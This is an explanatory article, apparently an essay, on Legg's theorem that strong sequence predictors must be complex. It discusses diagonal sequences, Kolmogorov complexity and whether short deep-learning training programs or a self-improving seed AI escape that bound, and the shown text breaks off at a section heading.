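# Does deep learning escape the rule that strong predictors must be complex? Short training programs, large data and the self-improving seed

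## What are a predictor, a training program and a self-improving seed?

Sequence prediction means guessing the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. The symbols may be letters, musical notes or 0s and 1s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained to guess the next piece of a document. In algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1960s, the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

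Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) used this measure to prove that any program that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, seems to get round this, because a fairly simple program produces a strong predictor. Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), for example, contains all the code needed to train and run a small ChatGPT-style model in 8,304 lines. The largest models take far more engineering, but even there engineers write only the code that trains the model.

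Whether there is a real conflict depends on what "complex" means and on which program one is measuring.

### Guessing the next symbol

The sequence 011011011... repeats the block 011 forever. A program can predict it by guessing the symbol that appeared three places back, or 0 if there is none. Its first three guesses are all 0, so it gets the first symbol right and the next two wrong. From the fourth symbol on, it copies the pattern and makes no more mistakes.

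Legg's definitions fit this example closely. A predictor p is a program that accepts any finite string of symbols, always halts, and returns a guess at the next symbol. It can learn to predict a sequence x₁x₂x₃... if every guess is right from some point on, meaning there is a number m such that p(x₁...xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for all n ≥ m. In the example, m is 3.

Under this definition, a program learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody can tell that the last one has happened. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all 0s from some point on, however long and disorderly the opening is. It fails on 011011011..., because it is wrong two times in three forever. A program that makes one mistake in every million symbols forever also fails to learn the sequence.

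Language models differ slightly from Legg's predictors. They work on tokens, which are chunks of text averaging three or four bytes, and they return a probability for every possible next token, where Legg's predictor returns a single guess. A token can be thought of as coming out one bit at a time. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), describes language models by a function f, where f(y) is the probability that the next bit is 1 given that the bits so far are y. Guessing whichever bit has the higher probability turns this into a predictor in Legg's sense. A language model also has a context window, a limit on how much preceding text it can take in, which Fortnow puts at about a million tokens for the leading models. A model that ignores everything earlier still returns a guess for every string, so it still counts as a predictor,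 though the limit can make its guesses worse.

Fortnow also explains why developers train on the next token rather than on whole documents. Any particular long document is so improbable that no collection of text would contain enough copies to estimate its probability, but short steps recur often enough to learn from.

### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Formally, K(x) = min{|q| : U(q) = x}, where |q| is the length of program q and U is a fixed programming language that can express any computation. Legg extends the definition to infinite sequences and to predictors. For an infinite sequence, the program must keep writing the sequence forever. For a predictor p, K(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as p, so padding a predictor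 with useless code does not raise its complexity.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example strings 0101010101 and 1001011100. Ten flips of a fair coin produce each with probability 1 in 1,024, yet the second looks more random. At ten symbols, the shortest programs that print them differ only slightly in length. The difference becomes enormous if both strings are continued to a million symbols, the first by alternating and the second by more coin flips. The Python program `print('01'*500000)` prints the first in 18 characters, or 144 bits. For the second, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that quotes the whole string, which takes about a million bits.

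The "almost certainly" comes from counting. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no short program. Finzi and colleagues state that the chance of n coin flips yielding a string with complexity n − c or less is below 2⁻ᶜ. For a million flips, the chance that the string can be compressed by 20 bits or more is therefore less than one in a million.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Let y be the million coin flips and let x be the same string with every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0. On its own, x is as complex as y, so K(x) is about a million bits. A program that is given y only has to swap the 0s and 1s, so K(x|y) is tiny. This difference matters when y is training text and x is a trained neural network.

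All these lengths depend on the programming language, but only to a limited degree. Suppose the shortest program for x in language B is 5,000 bits long. If you write an interpreter for B in language A and put it in front of those 5,000 bits, you get a program for x in A. The interpreter's length is the same whatever x is, so complexities in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the additive constant. Legg uses a small plus sign to mark inequalities that hold only up to such a constant.

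The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can matter a great deal for a single object. Someone could invent a language in which one symbol means "print this particular trained model". The model would have almost no complexity in that language, but an interpreter for the language written in Python would have to contain the whole model. Comparing two lengths is therefore safe only when the gap between them is much larger than any interpreter that people would reasonably use.

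Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time, so a program that prints its answer in a second counts the same as one of equal length that takes a billion years. Finzi and colleagues object that this assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For example, a cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a much longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. The string has low complexity, since the generator's code and the key are enough to reproduce it, but it looks random to anyone with limited time and no key. Fortnow proved a version of this for machine learning, showing that any efficiently computable model that predicts the generator's output at least as well as uniform guessing must itself be almost identical to uniform guessing.

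No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If a million-bit program could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order of length, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds two million bits. But the longer program would then describe that string in little more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

The length of any program that produces an object is an upper bound on the object's K. For example, a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program for the original file. Likewise, the size of a trained model's file is an upper bound on the model's complexity. The true figure may be far lower, and no measurement can determine how much lower. Trying all the shorter programs would not find the minimum, because some of them never finish and no general method can tell which ones will.

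### The program, the data and the model

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula containing adjustable numbers called weights. Its designers choose the form of the formula, called the architecture. The weights usually start as random numbers, so the network's first guesses are worthless.

Training improves the network's weights in small steps. The training program takes a stretch of text, runs the network on the opening tokens, and looks up the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 for a probability of 1/2, 2 for a probability of 1/4, and 0 for a probability of 1. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. The program's optimiser moves each weight slightly in its direction, and the process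 repeats with the next stretch of text. After enough steps, the developers stop training and keep the weights. From then on the network only makes predictions, which is called inference.

The training program, the data and the trained model are separate things, though people sometimes fail to distinguish them when they talk about "the AI". The training program is the code that defines the architecture, loss and optimiser and runs the loop that repeats the training steps. The data is the text it trains on. The trained model is the resulting predictor, which consists of the finished weights and the small amount of network code that does the arithmetic with them.

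In Karpathy's project, the code is far smaller than the training data or the resulting model. It comes to 333,989 characters, a third of a megabyte, including a web page for chatting with the model. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that the cheapest run, about four hours on rented hardware for around $100, trains on roughly 24 gigabytes of web text, about 70,000 times the size of the code, before further rounds on example conversations and test questions. The resulting model has about 561 million weights, which at four bytes each would fill 2.2 gigabytes, more than 6,000 times the size of the code.

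The code barely grows as the model gets larger. Karpathy also trained a version with 1.9 billion weights on 38 billion tokens, for about $800. He lists three changes that bring the cheapest run up to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model: downloading more text, raising the number of layers to 26, and processing the text in smaller batches so that the job fits in memory. Each is an edit to a line in a launch script. The models are still weak. Karpathy compares talking to the cheapest one to talking to a kindergartener, and says that even the larger one falls far short of GPT-5.

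The length of a training program depends on what one counts. Karpathy's *nanoGPT* reproduces the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, using a training loop of about 300 lines and a model definition of about 300 more, though both rely on large software libraries. His later *microgpt* implements the bare algorithm in 200 lines of Python with no libraries, and he describes everything else as "just efficiency". Kolmogorov complexity ignores speed, so it doesn't count code that only makes training faster, but a 200-line script in plain Python would be far too slow to train a large model.

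The disproportion is even greater for the leading models, which Fortnow says have about a trillion weights and hundreds of trillions of training tokens, and take months to train but only seconds or minutes to answer. He describes the weights as a kind of lossy compression of the data, which keeps much of what the text contains and discards the rest. In *Machine Learning and Complexity* (Computational Complexity, 2026), his plain-language account of the same work, he adds that the weights also hold "the extra computation needed to process that data".

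Fortnow describes the contrast between code and weights in terms of uniform and nonuniform algorithms. An algorithm is uniform if one program handles inputs of every length, as a sorting routine does. A nonuniform algorithm may use a different program for each length or, equivalently, a stored table of extra information called advice. For decades this distinction looked like a technicality. In Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), Fortnow says that the weights of a neural network are advice, learned in a long process beforehand and replaced whenever the developers retrain, and that they are much more useful than he had expected. The training program that produces the weights is typically uniform, like a conventional algorithm, but the trained model is nonuniform, a kind of algorithm that programmers rarely used to make.

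### The seed

A seed is a small starting program meant to become highly capable by improving itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and describes a system that starts with very little intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reaches or exceeds human-level intelligence.

Deep learning gives this idea some support, because a small training program produces a far more capable one. But the training program does not rewrite itself, and it takes in a vast amount of text that people wrote. AlphaZero, which learned board games without studying any human games, is harder to classify. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are easy to describe, yet the trained model is large and plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues find it "surprisingly tricky" to say where the information in its weights came from.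 *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys self-improving programs, including the limits that computation puts on them.

The first question is whether deep learning really escapes Legg's theorem. With the data and the random starting numbers fixed, a training program turns data into weights, so its length is an upper bound on K(weights | data). That length alone does not bound K(weights), which may be the only quantity the theorem concerns. The second question is where a self-improving seed, a small program that grows into a strong predictor, would get the complexity it needs if strong predictors must be complex. Its own computation might supply that complexity, or it might need the world's data.

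## What does the proof that strong predictors must be complex establish?

Legg wanted to know whether a computer could come close to a predictor that exists only in theory. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method that considers every program that could be generating a sequence, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions for the next symbol. The method can be written down in a few lines, and it learns quickly. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) states that, for predictors of this kind, the total expected error over an endless sequence is at most log(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true source of the data. A program L bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so the total expected error is at most roughly proportional to L.

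No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Some programs eventually stop producing symbols, and no general method can identify them, so a computer cannot determine when it has finished calculating the average. Legg asked whether a predictor that a computer can run could be nearly as general and still simple. He made the task as easy as he could by allowing the predictor unlimited time and memory, giving it as much of the sequence as it needs, and testing it only on computable sequences, meaning those that some program can write out. The predictor succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

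### Simple predictors can learn complex sequences

Any single computable sequence is easy to predict (Lemma 3.1). A predictor can contain the program that generates the sequence, run it, and return the next symbol without using its observations. This predictor is barely longer than the program inside it, but it is useless on almost any other sequence.

A predictor can also be far simpler than a sequence it learns. A sequence of a million coin flips followed by endless 0s has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it after about half a million mistakes. Lemma 3.2 generalizes this example, showing that the same predictor learns sequences of arbitrarily high complexity.

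That example may seem like a cheat, since all the complexity is in the opening. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), gives a better one, in which the million coin flips repeat for ever. The rest of the sequence from any point still contains the whole block, so it stays complex, but a short program can learn to predict it. The program tries pairs of numbers (*a*, *b*) in a fixed order, starting with (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3). For each pair, it checks whether the symbols so far consist of an opening of *a* symbols followed by a repeating block of *b* symbols. It takes the first pair that fits and predicts that the block will continue to repeat. If no pair fits, it guesses a fixed symbol. More symbols rule out more of the wrong pairs, and eventually the program stops making mistakes.

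This program learns every sequence that ends in a repeating block, however long the block is. According to the thesis, a more elaborate version can learn every primitive recursive sequence, which is roughly every sequence a program can write using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start.

The complexity of a sequence is therefore a poor guide to how complex a predictor must be to learn it. This left open the possibility Legg cared about, that a simple predictor could learn every sequence up to some high complexity, rather than only some of them.

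### Every predictor has a sequence that defeats it

A predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 on a tie, learns any sequence that is all 0s or all 1s from some point on. Running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess produces a sequence that it always predicts wrongly.

| Symbols so far | Predictor's guess | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|
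| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

After each 1, there have been more 1s than 0s, so the predictor guesses 1 and the next symbol is 0. After each 0, the counts are equal, so it guesses 0 and the next symbol is 1. The diagonal sequence is 101010..., and the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

Almost anyone would spot this pattern, and the repeating-block program learns it. If its fixed symbol is 0, it gets the first and third symbols wrong and makes no mistakes after that, because an opening 1 followed by a repeating 01 fits everything it sees. But the repeating-block program has a diagonal sequence too. That sequence begins 11001110 and never settles into a repeating block, because if it did, the program would learn it. A richer predictor could learn this sequence as well, but it would have a diagonal sequence of its own.

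Lemma 3.3 says that this always works. For any predictor p, set x₁ = 1 − p(λ), where λ is the empty string, then x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on. The predictor p is wrong about every symbol. The lemma also bounds the complexity of the sequence, and the rest of the proof depends on this bound. Suppose p is a Python function that takes the symbols so far and returns 0 or 1. Two more lines are enough to write out its diagonal sequence:

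```
s=''
while 1:b=str(1-p(s));print(b);s+=b
```

These lines take 40 characters, or 320 bits, no matter how long p is or how well it predicts. The diagonal sequence is therefore at most 320 bits more complex than the predictor it defeats. This constant would be different in another programming language.

The construction requires p to be a program that halts on every input, because the generator runs a copy of p and could otherwise wait forever on one symbol. Solomonoff's predictor does not meet these conditions, which is how it can learn every computable sequence.

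Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that any computable approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, such as a version that stops each program after a fixed number of steps, is itself a computable predictor. It therefore has a diagonal sequence like any other and cannot learn every computable sequence, which was the reason for approximating Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg also considers allowing procedures that approach their answer over unlimited time without ever signalling that they have finished. A version of the diagonal argument rules out a universal predictor in that setting as well.

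The idea predates Legg's 2006 paper. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method for inductive reasoning, showing that no computable method can detect every computable pattern. *Antipredictable Sequences* (1998) shows the same thing with a simple neural network that predicts bits, and includes the claim that a program no more complicated than the predictor can generate the sequence that defeats it. In his thesis, Legg calls the elementary results of this kind well known. His 2006 paper states the bound in terms of Kolmogorov complexity and uses it to work out how complex a predictor has to be.

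The argument also applies if p returns a probability for each symbol, as a language model does. In Sterkenburg's version, the generator computes p's probabilities at each step and writes a symbol to which p gave a probability of 1/2 or less. p then loses at least one bit on every symbol, which is no better than a fair coin would do. A predictor that contains the generating program has no loss on the same sequence. If p guesses at random, the generator can simulate p for long enough to estimate which symbol p is less likely to guess, and write that one. Legg concludes that randomness complicates the analysis without removing the problem, so he works only with deterministic predictors.

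### From one failure to a lower bound

Suppose p belongs to P_n, meaning that it learns every sequence of complexity n or less. By Lemma 3.3, p has a diagonal sequence that it does not learn, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. But the diagonal sequence is at most a constant c more complex than p, so K(p) > n − c. This is the main theorem, Theorem 4.3.

The theorem implies, for example, that a predictor whose shortest definition in Python is 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, is wrong about every symbol of some sequence whose complexity is at most 1,320 bits. It therefore cannot learn every sequence up to that complexity. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must have a shortest definition longer than 9,680 bits.

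Even for n = 1,000, belonging to P_n is a demanding requirement. The predictor must learn every sequence that a program of up to 125 characters (1,000 bits) can write, including the output of programs that take an astronomically long time to find their next symbol. For example, a Python program of under 70 characters can write the sequence with a 1 at each prime position and a 0 everywhere else.

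Each predictor p has many diagonal sequences. The construction can begin after any opening string, and p will then be wrong about every later symbol. Different openings of the same length give different sequences, and a 100-bit opening adds about 100 bits to the complexity. So once n exceeds K(p) by 100 bits plus a constant, there are at least 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of complexity n or less that p never learns.

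Complexity is necessary for strength in Legg's sense, but it is far from sufficient. For example, a predictor could contain a million coin flips, guess them in order whatever it observes, and guess 0 from then on. Its complexity would be about a million bits, yet it would learn exactly the same sequences as the predictor that always guesses 0.

In his thesis, Legg extends the result to reinforcement learning, where a program chooses actions to collect rewards. Such a program has to predict, explicitly or implicitly, which actions will bring rewards, so a very powerful one must be complex for the same reason.

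### A predictor that nearly meets the bound

Strong predictors exist, and their complexity need not be vastly greater than n. Lemma 4.2 gives a predictor in P_n whose complexity is about n + 2 log₂ n bits.

This predictor stores two numbers, n and h, where h is how many programs of at most n bits write an infinite sequence. After seeing k symbols, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have written at least k + 1 symbols. Of these h programs, it keeps those whose first k symbols match what it has observed, picks the first in a fixed order, and returns that program's next symbol. If none match, it returns a fixed symbol.

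The predictor always halts, because h of the programs write forever and so will eventually reach k + 1 symbols. At first, some of the h programs it finds may later get stuck, and these may cause mistakes. But only finitely many programs have n bits or less, so there is a longest output among those that get stuck. Beyond that length, only the h programs that write forever are left. They write at most h different sequences, and a long enough opening tells these apart. From then on, if the observed sequence has complexity n or less, every guess is right.

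Nearly all of the predictor's complexity comes from the number h. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 programs of n bits or less, so h takes up to n + 1 bits, and marking where it ends takes about 2 log₂(n + 1) more. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code for the procedure. The simplest predictor that learns everything up to complexity n therefore has complexity n, to within a constant and a term logarithmic in n.

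It follows that no program much shorter than n bits can print h, however long it runs. If such a program existed, we could put it into the predictor in place of h, and the resulting predictor would be in P_n but simpler than Theorem 4.3 allows.

A predictor like this exists for every n. But Legg's Theorem 7.1 proves that, for any consistent formal system able to express membership in P_n, there is a limit on n beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular program belongs to P_n. He puts this limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices.

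### What watching the sequence cannot supply

A simple program cannot get around the theorem by picking up the complexity it needs from data, because the bound already applies to predictors that learn. The definitions let a predictor receive all the symbols so far, store and analyse them in any way, and make any finite number of mistakes while it learns.

In section 6 of his paper, Legg describes the extra complexity as "special information which cannot be learnt just through observing the sequence". The predictor must contain this information before it sees any of the sequence, and the theorem holds whether a programmer put it there or training on other data did.

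One example of this information is the number h in the predictor of Lemma 4.2, which specifies how many programs to wait for. Without h, the predictor has no reliable way to decide when to stop waiting. After k symbols, several programs have matched everything so far, but some of them have not yet written symbol k + 1, and each of these might be about to write it or might never do so. If the predictor waits for a program that never writes it, it never returns a guess, and so it is not a predictor. If it stops waiting too early, it may drop the program that generates the sequence. The observed symbols don't settle which case holds, because they don't show how long the next symbol should take to compute.

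Predictors in P_n must learn many sequences, but some sequences are hard to learn even on their own. Legg's Theorem 6.1 shows that for each n there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although the sequence itself has a complexity of only about n + 2 log₂ n bits. Not all complex sequences are this hard, since a tiny predictor learns the repeated coin flips, whose complexity is a million bits.

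The proof uses a predictor that supervises other predictors. It gathers all the predictors shorter than n bits, counts the mistakes each has made on the sequence so far, and copies the guess of the one with the fewest. It stores the number of these predictors so that it can tell when it has found them all, much as the earlier predictor stores h. The supervisor is wrong at every step of its own diagonal sequence, so whichever predictor it copies is wrong at that step too. If any short predictor made only, say, 50 mistakes in total, the supervisor would only ever copy predictors with 50 mistakes or fewer. But each copy adds a mistake to one of finitely many predictors, so eventually all of them would have more than 50, including that one. Every short predictor therefore makes infinitely many mistakes, and none of them learns the sequence.

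### The sequences that demand complexity are slow to generate

Without a known bound on how long programs take, a predictor can set a time limit, as the one in Lemma 6.2 does. After observing n symbols, it runs every program of n bits or fewer for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps the programs that have written at least n + 1 symbols and whose first n symbols match those observed. It then predicts the next symbol written by whichever of these programs comes first in a fixed order. If no program qualifies, it predicts 1.

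This is one fixed, short program that contains no large number such as h. Yet it learns every sequence that some program can generate quickly enough, taking fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce the nth symbol from some point on. Once n is also at least the length of that program, the program is always among the candidates. The next observed symbol permanently rules out any earlier candidate that led to a wrong guess. Only finitely many programs come earlier in the order, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

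The time limit allows a generator up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, by the hundredth symbol. A real computer writing symbols at a steady pace uses a number of steps roughly proportional to n, far below the limit. Legg notes that the predictor would still be short if 2ⁿ were replaced by a much faster-growing computable function, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. So any sequence that only a complex predictor can learn must be practically impossible to generate. Legg identifies these sequences as the source of the whole difficulty.

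Read literally, the theorem requires a strong predictor to be complex only because it must also predict sequences that nobody could ever produce. The short program in Lemma 6.2 can predict any sequence that a physical computer could keep producing.

This predictor is very slow. After 20 symbols, a single guess takes about 4 trillion steps, which is over an hour at a billion steps a second, and each further symbol multiplies the work by four. After 100 symbols, the predictor runs about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. That is 2²⁰², or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰, steps per guess, which would take about 2 × 10³⁵ years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Even then, it runs only programs of up to 100 bits, or 12 characters of Python. It includes programs of 125 characters only after 1,000 symbols, when each guess takes more than 10⁶⁰² steps.

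The number of mistakes can also be very large, because the program that generates the sequence may come after a huge number of others in the order, and each of those could cause one wrong guess before it is eliminated. A generator 1,000 bits long may have around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs before it. The predictor still counts as having learned the sequence, since the definition requires only that the number of mistakes be finite. Legg and colleagues find a similar gap between two ways of using a set of hypotheses. The guarantee for a weighted average of all of them depends on log(1/w), while the guarantee for always following the single most probable hypothesis depends on 1/w, which is exponentially larger. They add that the second method often does much better than its guarantee.

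### What changes when time is limited

The diagonal argument also works for predictors that answer in reasonable time, as any useful predictor must. Legg remarks that the proof of Lemma 3.3 uses only one operation beyond running the predictor, which is to flip its output between 0 and 1. This adds almost no computing time under any sensible measure. So if a measure of complexity takes time into account, the diagonal sequence is still hardly more complex than the predictor, and a version of Theorem 4.3 follows. The same is true of measures that count memory. Legg repeats the point in his thesis and in the 2008 paper with Poland and Zeugmann.

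For example, suppose a predictor is 1,000 characters of Python and needs about k steps to make a guess after k symbols. Its diagonal sequence has a program of 1,040 characters, which takes slightly more than k steps per symbol. Writing the first million symbols takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps, or about eight minutes at a billion steps a second. So a predictor that runs quickly has a diagonal sequence that can be generated quickly. The fast predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong, although the predictor of Lemma 6.2 would learn it if anyone could run that predictor.

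Suppose a predictor learns every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate at a certain speed. Then the predictor is either longer than n bits minus a constant or slower per symbol than those programs. The predictor of Lemma 6.2 is short, but it is so slow that its own diagonal sequence lies outside the class it learns.

This form of the argument matters more for practical machine learning than Theorem 4.3 does, because ordinary computers can produce the sequences involved. It is also less complete, since Legg gives it as a remark of a few sentences and proves no counterpart to Lemma 4.2 establishing how complex a fast predictor must be to learn every sequence that can be generated with a given amount of computation. The diagonal sequence is also constructed for one particular predictor, so the argument does not show that a fast predictor would meet anything like it in practice.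 However, cryptography provides sequences that take little computation to generate and are thought to look random to any fast predictor without the secret key.

Legg considers changing the assumptions to get a more useful theory. Limiting only the generator's time makes the problem trivial, because the predictor of Lemma 6.2 then learns everything. Limiting only the generator's memory also makes it trivial, because a program with fixed memory must eventually repeat itself. He suggests that the only reasonable option may be to restrict both the generators and the predictors, and perhaps to ask how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it eventually does. He leaves that problem open and expects it to be much harder to analyse.

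## Is a short training program a counterexample to the proof?

A counterexample would be a single predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity far above its own. Deep learning does not supply one, because training involves two predictors and Legg's theorem holds for both. The first is the short training program, which can predict a sequence by training on the part it has seen. The second is the trained model, which has already learned from a large body of other text when the sequence begins and can be far more complex.

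### The training program on its own

Suppose the training program, L, is 10,000 characters of self-contained Python, or 80,000 bits. Real training programs use large libraries, which would add to the length. To predict a sequence, L resets the weights to their initial values after every symbol, trains for a fixed number of steps on all the symbols so far, and guesses whichever symbol then has the higher probability.

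To count as a predictor, L must always make the same guess from the same symbols, so it draws its initial weights from a pseudorandom generator and keeps the generator's starting number in its code. This number, called the random seed, is unrelated to the self-improving seed. L must also stop training eventually, because a program that trained until its loss fell below some threshold might run forever on a hard sequence and never return a guess.

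L therefore has a diagonal sequence, and it predicts every symbol of that sequence wrong no matter how many it has trained on. The program that generates the sequence contains a copy of L and is 320 bits longer than L, so the sequence has a complexity of at most 80,320 bits. Adding layers or training steps does not help, because the change takes only a few characters in L and the generator's copy of L then has the same extra layers and steps.

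L hardly grows more complex as it trains on this sequence, even though after a trillion symbols it could hold a billion finished weights. The first k symbols determine the weights, and L's code plus the generator's extra lines can regenerate those symbols. A complete description of the weights therefore needs only L, the extra lines and the number k. Legg encodes a whole number k in at most log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k + 1 bits, which is 52 bits for a trillion. The billion weights would have a complexity of about 80,400 bits, or ten kilobytes. Data makes the weights complex only if it contains something that the program could not have produced.

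### The trained model

Now let D be a corpus, such as a collection of web text, and let M_D be the model that L produces from it. One way to write a program for M_D is to put together the shortest program for L, the shortest program for D and the random seed s. The combined program regenerates D, trains on it, and then uses the finished network to predict whatever sequence comes next. So

K(M_D) ≤ K(L) + K(D) + K(s) + a small term.

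The small term covers the fixed code that joins the pieces and the numbers that mark where each piece ends. If the shortest program for D is a trillion bits long, marking its end takes about 52 bits.

Theorem 4.3 gives a lower bound, K(M_D) > n − c, if M_D belongs to P_n. Combined with the upper bound, this sets a minimum complexity for the corpus. With an 80,000-bit L and a 64-bit random seed, M_D can learn every sequence of complexity up to a billion bits only if K(D) is at least about 999.9 million bits. That is about 125 megabytes after the best possible compression. A short training program can therefore produce a strong predictor without contradicting the theorem, provided the corpus supplies the rest of the complexity.

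The random seed is a small term only because real training programs use pseudorandom numbers. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) counts the random bits used to order the training examples, and notes that longer training uses more of them. Shuffling a million examples takes about 18.5 million random bits for each pass through the data. If these bits were truly random, they could add complexity to the weights beyond what comes from the code and the corpus.

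That extra complexity need not make the predictor more complex, because K(M_D) measures the complexity of the function the network computes, not of its list of weights. The same paper points out that a network with random weights may compute a simple function, even though the list of weights is complex. In the extreme case where every number in the last layer is 0, the network gives all symbols equal probability, whatever its other billion weights are.

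*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) uses a thought experiment to explain another reason a large network can have a short description. Suppose you pick complete sets of weights at random until one fits every training example. To describe the result, you need only the random seed and the number of sets you tried. If one set in 2¹⁰⁰ fits, that number takes about 100 bits to write, even for a network with a billion weights.

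So K(L) + K(D) + K(s) is an upper bound, and the model's complexity may be far below it. The number of bits in the weights gives another upper bound. Fortnow treats a model's complexity as dominated by its number of weights, which the developers choose before training. In the cheapest nanochat run, the weights take up about 18 billion bits and the compressed training text about 192 billion, so the weights give the smaller upper bound. Measuring how close the trained model's complexity comes to that bound is a separate problem.

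Neither ceiling depends on computing time. Raising the number of training steps from 1,000 to 10²⁰ adds 17 digits to the code, or 136 bits. The two resulting models might differ enormously in skill, yet the ceiling on their complexity is almost the same. Fortnow lists both time and data among the things that weights capture, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count time.

### Models that stop learning

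Developers usually freeze the weights before people use a model. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that such a model does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel replies that models do adapt to what is in their context, for example when one abandons a failed approach to a maths problem halfway through. Legg's definition allows both kinds of adaptation, because a predictor is a function of all the symbols so far. It may store what it learns in its weights or work it out again from the earlier symbols each time.

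However, a frozen model with a limited context window has a severe weakness under this definition: it can permanently stop making mistakes only on sequences that end in a repeating block. Suppose its guess depends only on the last w bits and it makes no mistakes after some point. From then on, each symbol is determined by the w bits before it. Only 2ʷ different windows exist, so one must eventually occur again, and the sequence then repeats what followed that window the first time.

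So no frozen model of this kind can learn the sequence with a 1 at each prime position, because that sequence never settles into a repeating block. A Python program of under 70 characters can print the sequence, so the model is not in P_n even for n = 560, whatever its size or training text. This may not matter in practice, because with a window of a million tokens, the first unavoidable mistake could come later in the sequence than any computer will ever reach.

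Giving the model storage that can grow removes this particular limit. Fortnow argues that a network with only about a hundred layers can carry out long computations if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, or if it writes and runs code. Code can use files outside the window. The predictor is then the whole system of model, code and files, and that system also has a diagonal sequence.

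### Data can add complexity without adding strength

Deep learning doesn't refute the theorem, but it can be said to escape it in the sense that engineers don't have to write the complexity by hand. They write L, and the rest comes from D. Whether enough data also makes a model strong in Legg's sense depends entirely on what the data contains, as a deliberately artificial training program shows.

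Let L treat its corpus as a program and run it. In Python this takes 23 characters:

```
L=lambda D,x:eval(D)(x)
```

If D is the text of a predictor, M_D is that predictor. For example, if D is `lambda s:0`, M_D always guesses 0. L is almost as simple as a program can be, and all the complexity of M_D comes from the corpus D.

Suppose we give L two corpora of about a million bits each. One contains the predictor of Lemma 4.2, which stores how many programs up to a given length write forever. The other contains the table of coin flips from the previous section, which predicts its stored bits in order regardless of its input and predicts 0 after that.

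| What D holds | Complexity of D, apart from a little fixed code | Sequences that M_D learns |
|---|---|---|
| The Lemma 4.2 predictor for n = 1,000,000 | at most about 1,000,041 bits | Every sequence of complexity up to a million bits |
| A million coin flips to guess in order, then 0s | about 1,000,000 bits | Only sequences that end in 0s |

The two models have the same training program and almost the same complexity. Only a sequence of complexity greater than a million bits can defeat the first, but the output of the 16-character program `while 1:print(1)` defeats the second. Theorem 4.3 guarantees that every predictor fails on some sequence not much more complex than the predictor, but a badly chosen predictor can also fail on a far simpler sequence.

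The first row proves that a short training program and the right corpus can produce a member of P_n, but it gives no way to obtain the corpus. Whoever writes D must already have the number that the predictor stores, since no much shorter program can compute it. At this n, Legg's Theorem 7.1 also rules out proving that the resulting model belongs to P_n.

This L is not a predictor, because some corpora contain programs that never finish. A time limit would make it one, and it would then have a diagonal sequence of very low complexity, like any other short predictor.

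With an ordinary learning method, a corpus may add no strength. For example, the repeating-block program learns a sequence if and only if the sequence ends in a repeating block. If it reads a gigabyte of web text before the test sequence starts, it still learns exactly the same sequences, because the added text does not change how a sequence ends. It may even need longer to learn them, because it now has to find an opening that covers all the text.

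Real networks can also gain complexity without becoming better at their task. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tracks networks' complexity during training by compressing them, discarding some detail, and using the size of the compressed file as an upper bound. The networks' complexity rose as they memorised their training examples. Those trained without regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions, never found a simple solution and never learned to handle new examples. The added complexity did not improve even their accuracy on new examples, which is a much easier standard than membership of P_n.

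### Sutton's advice to build in only the methods

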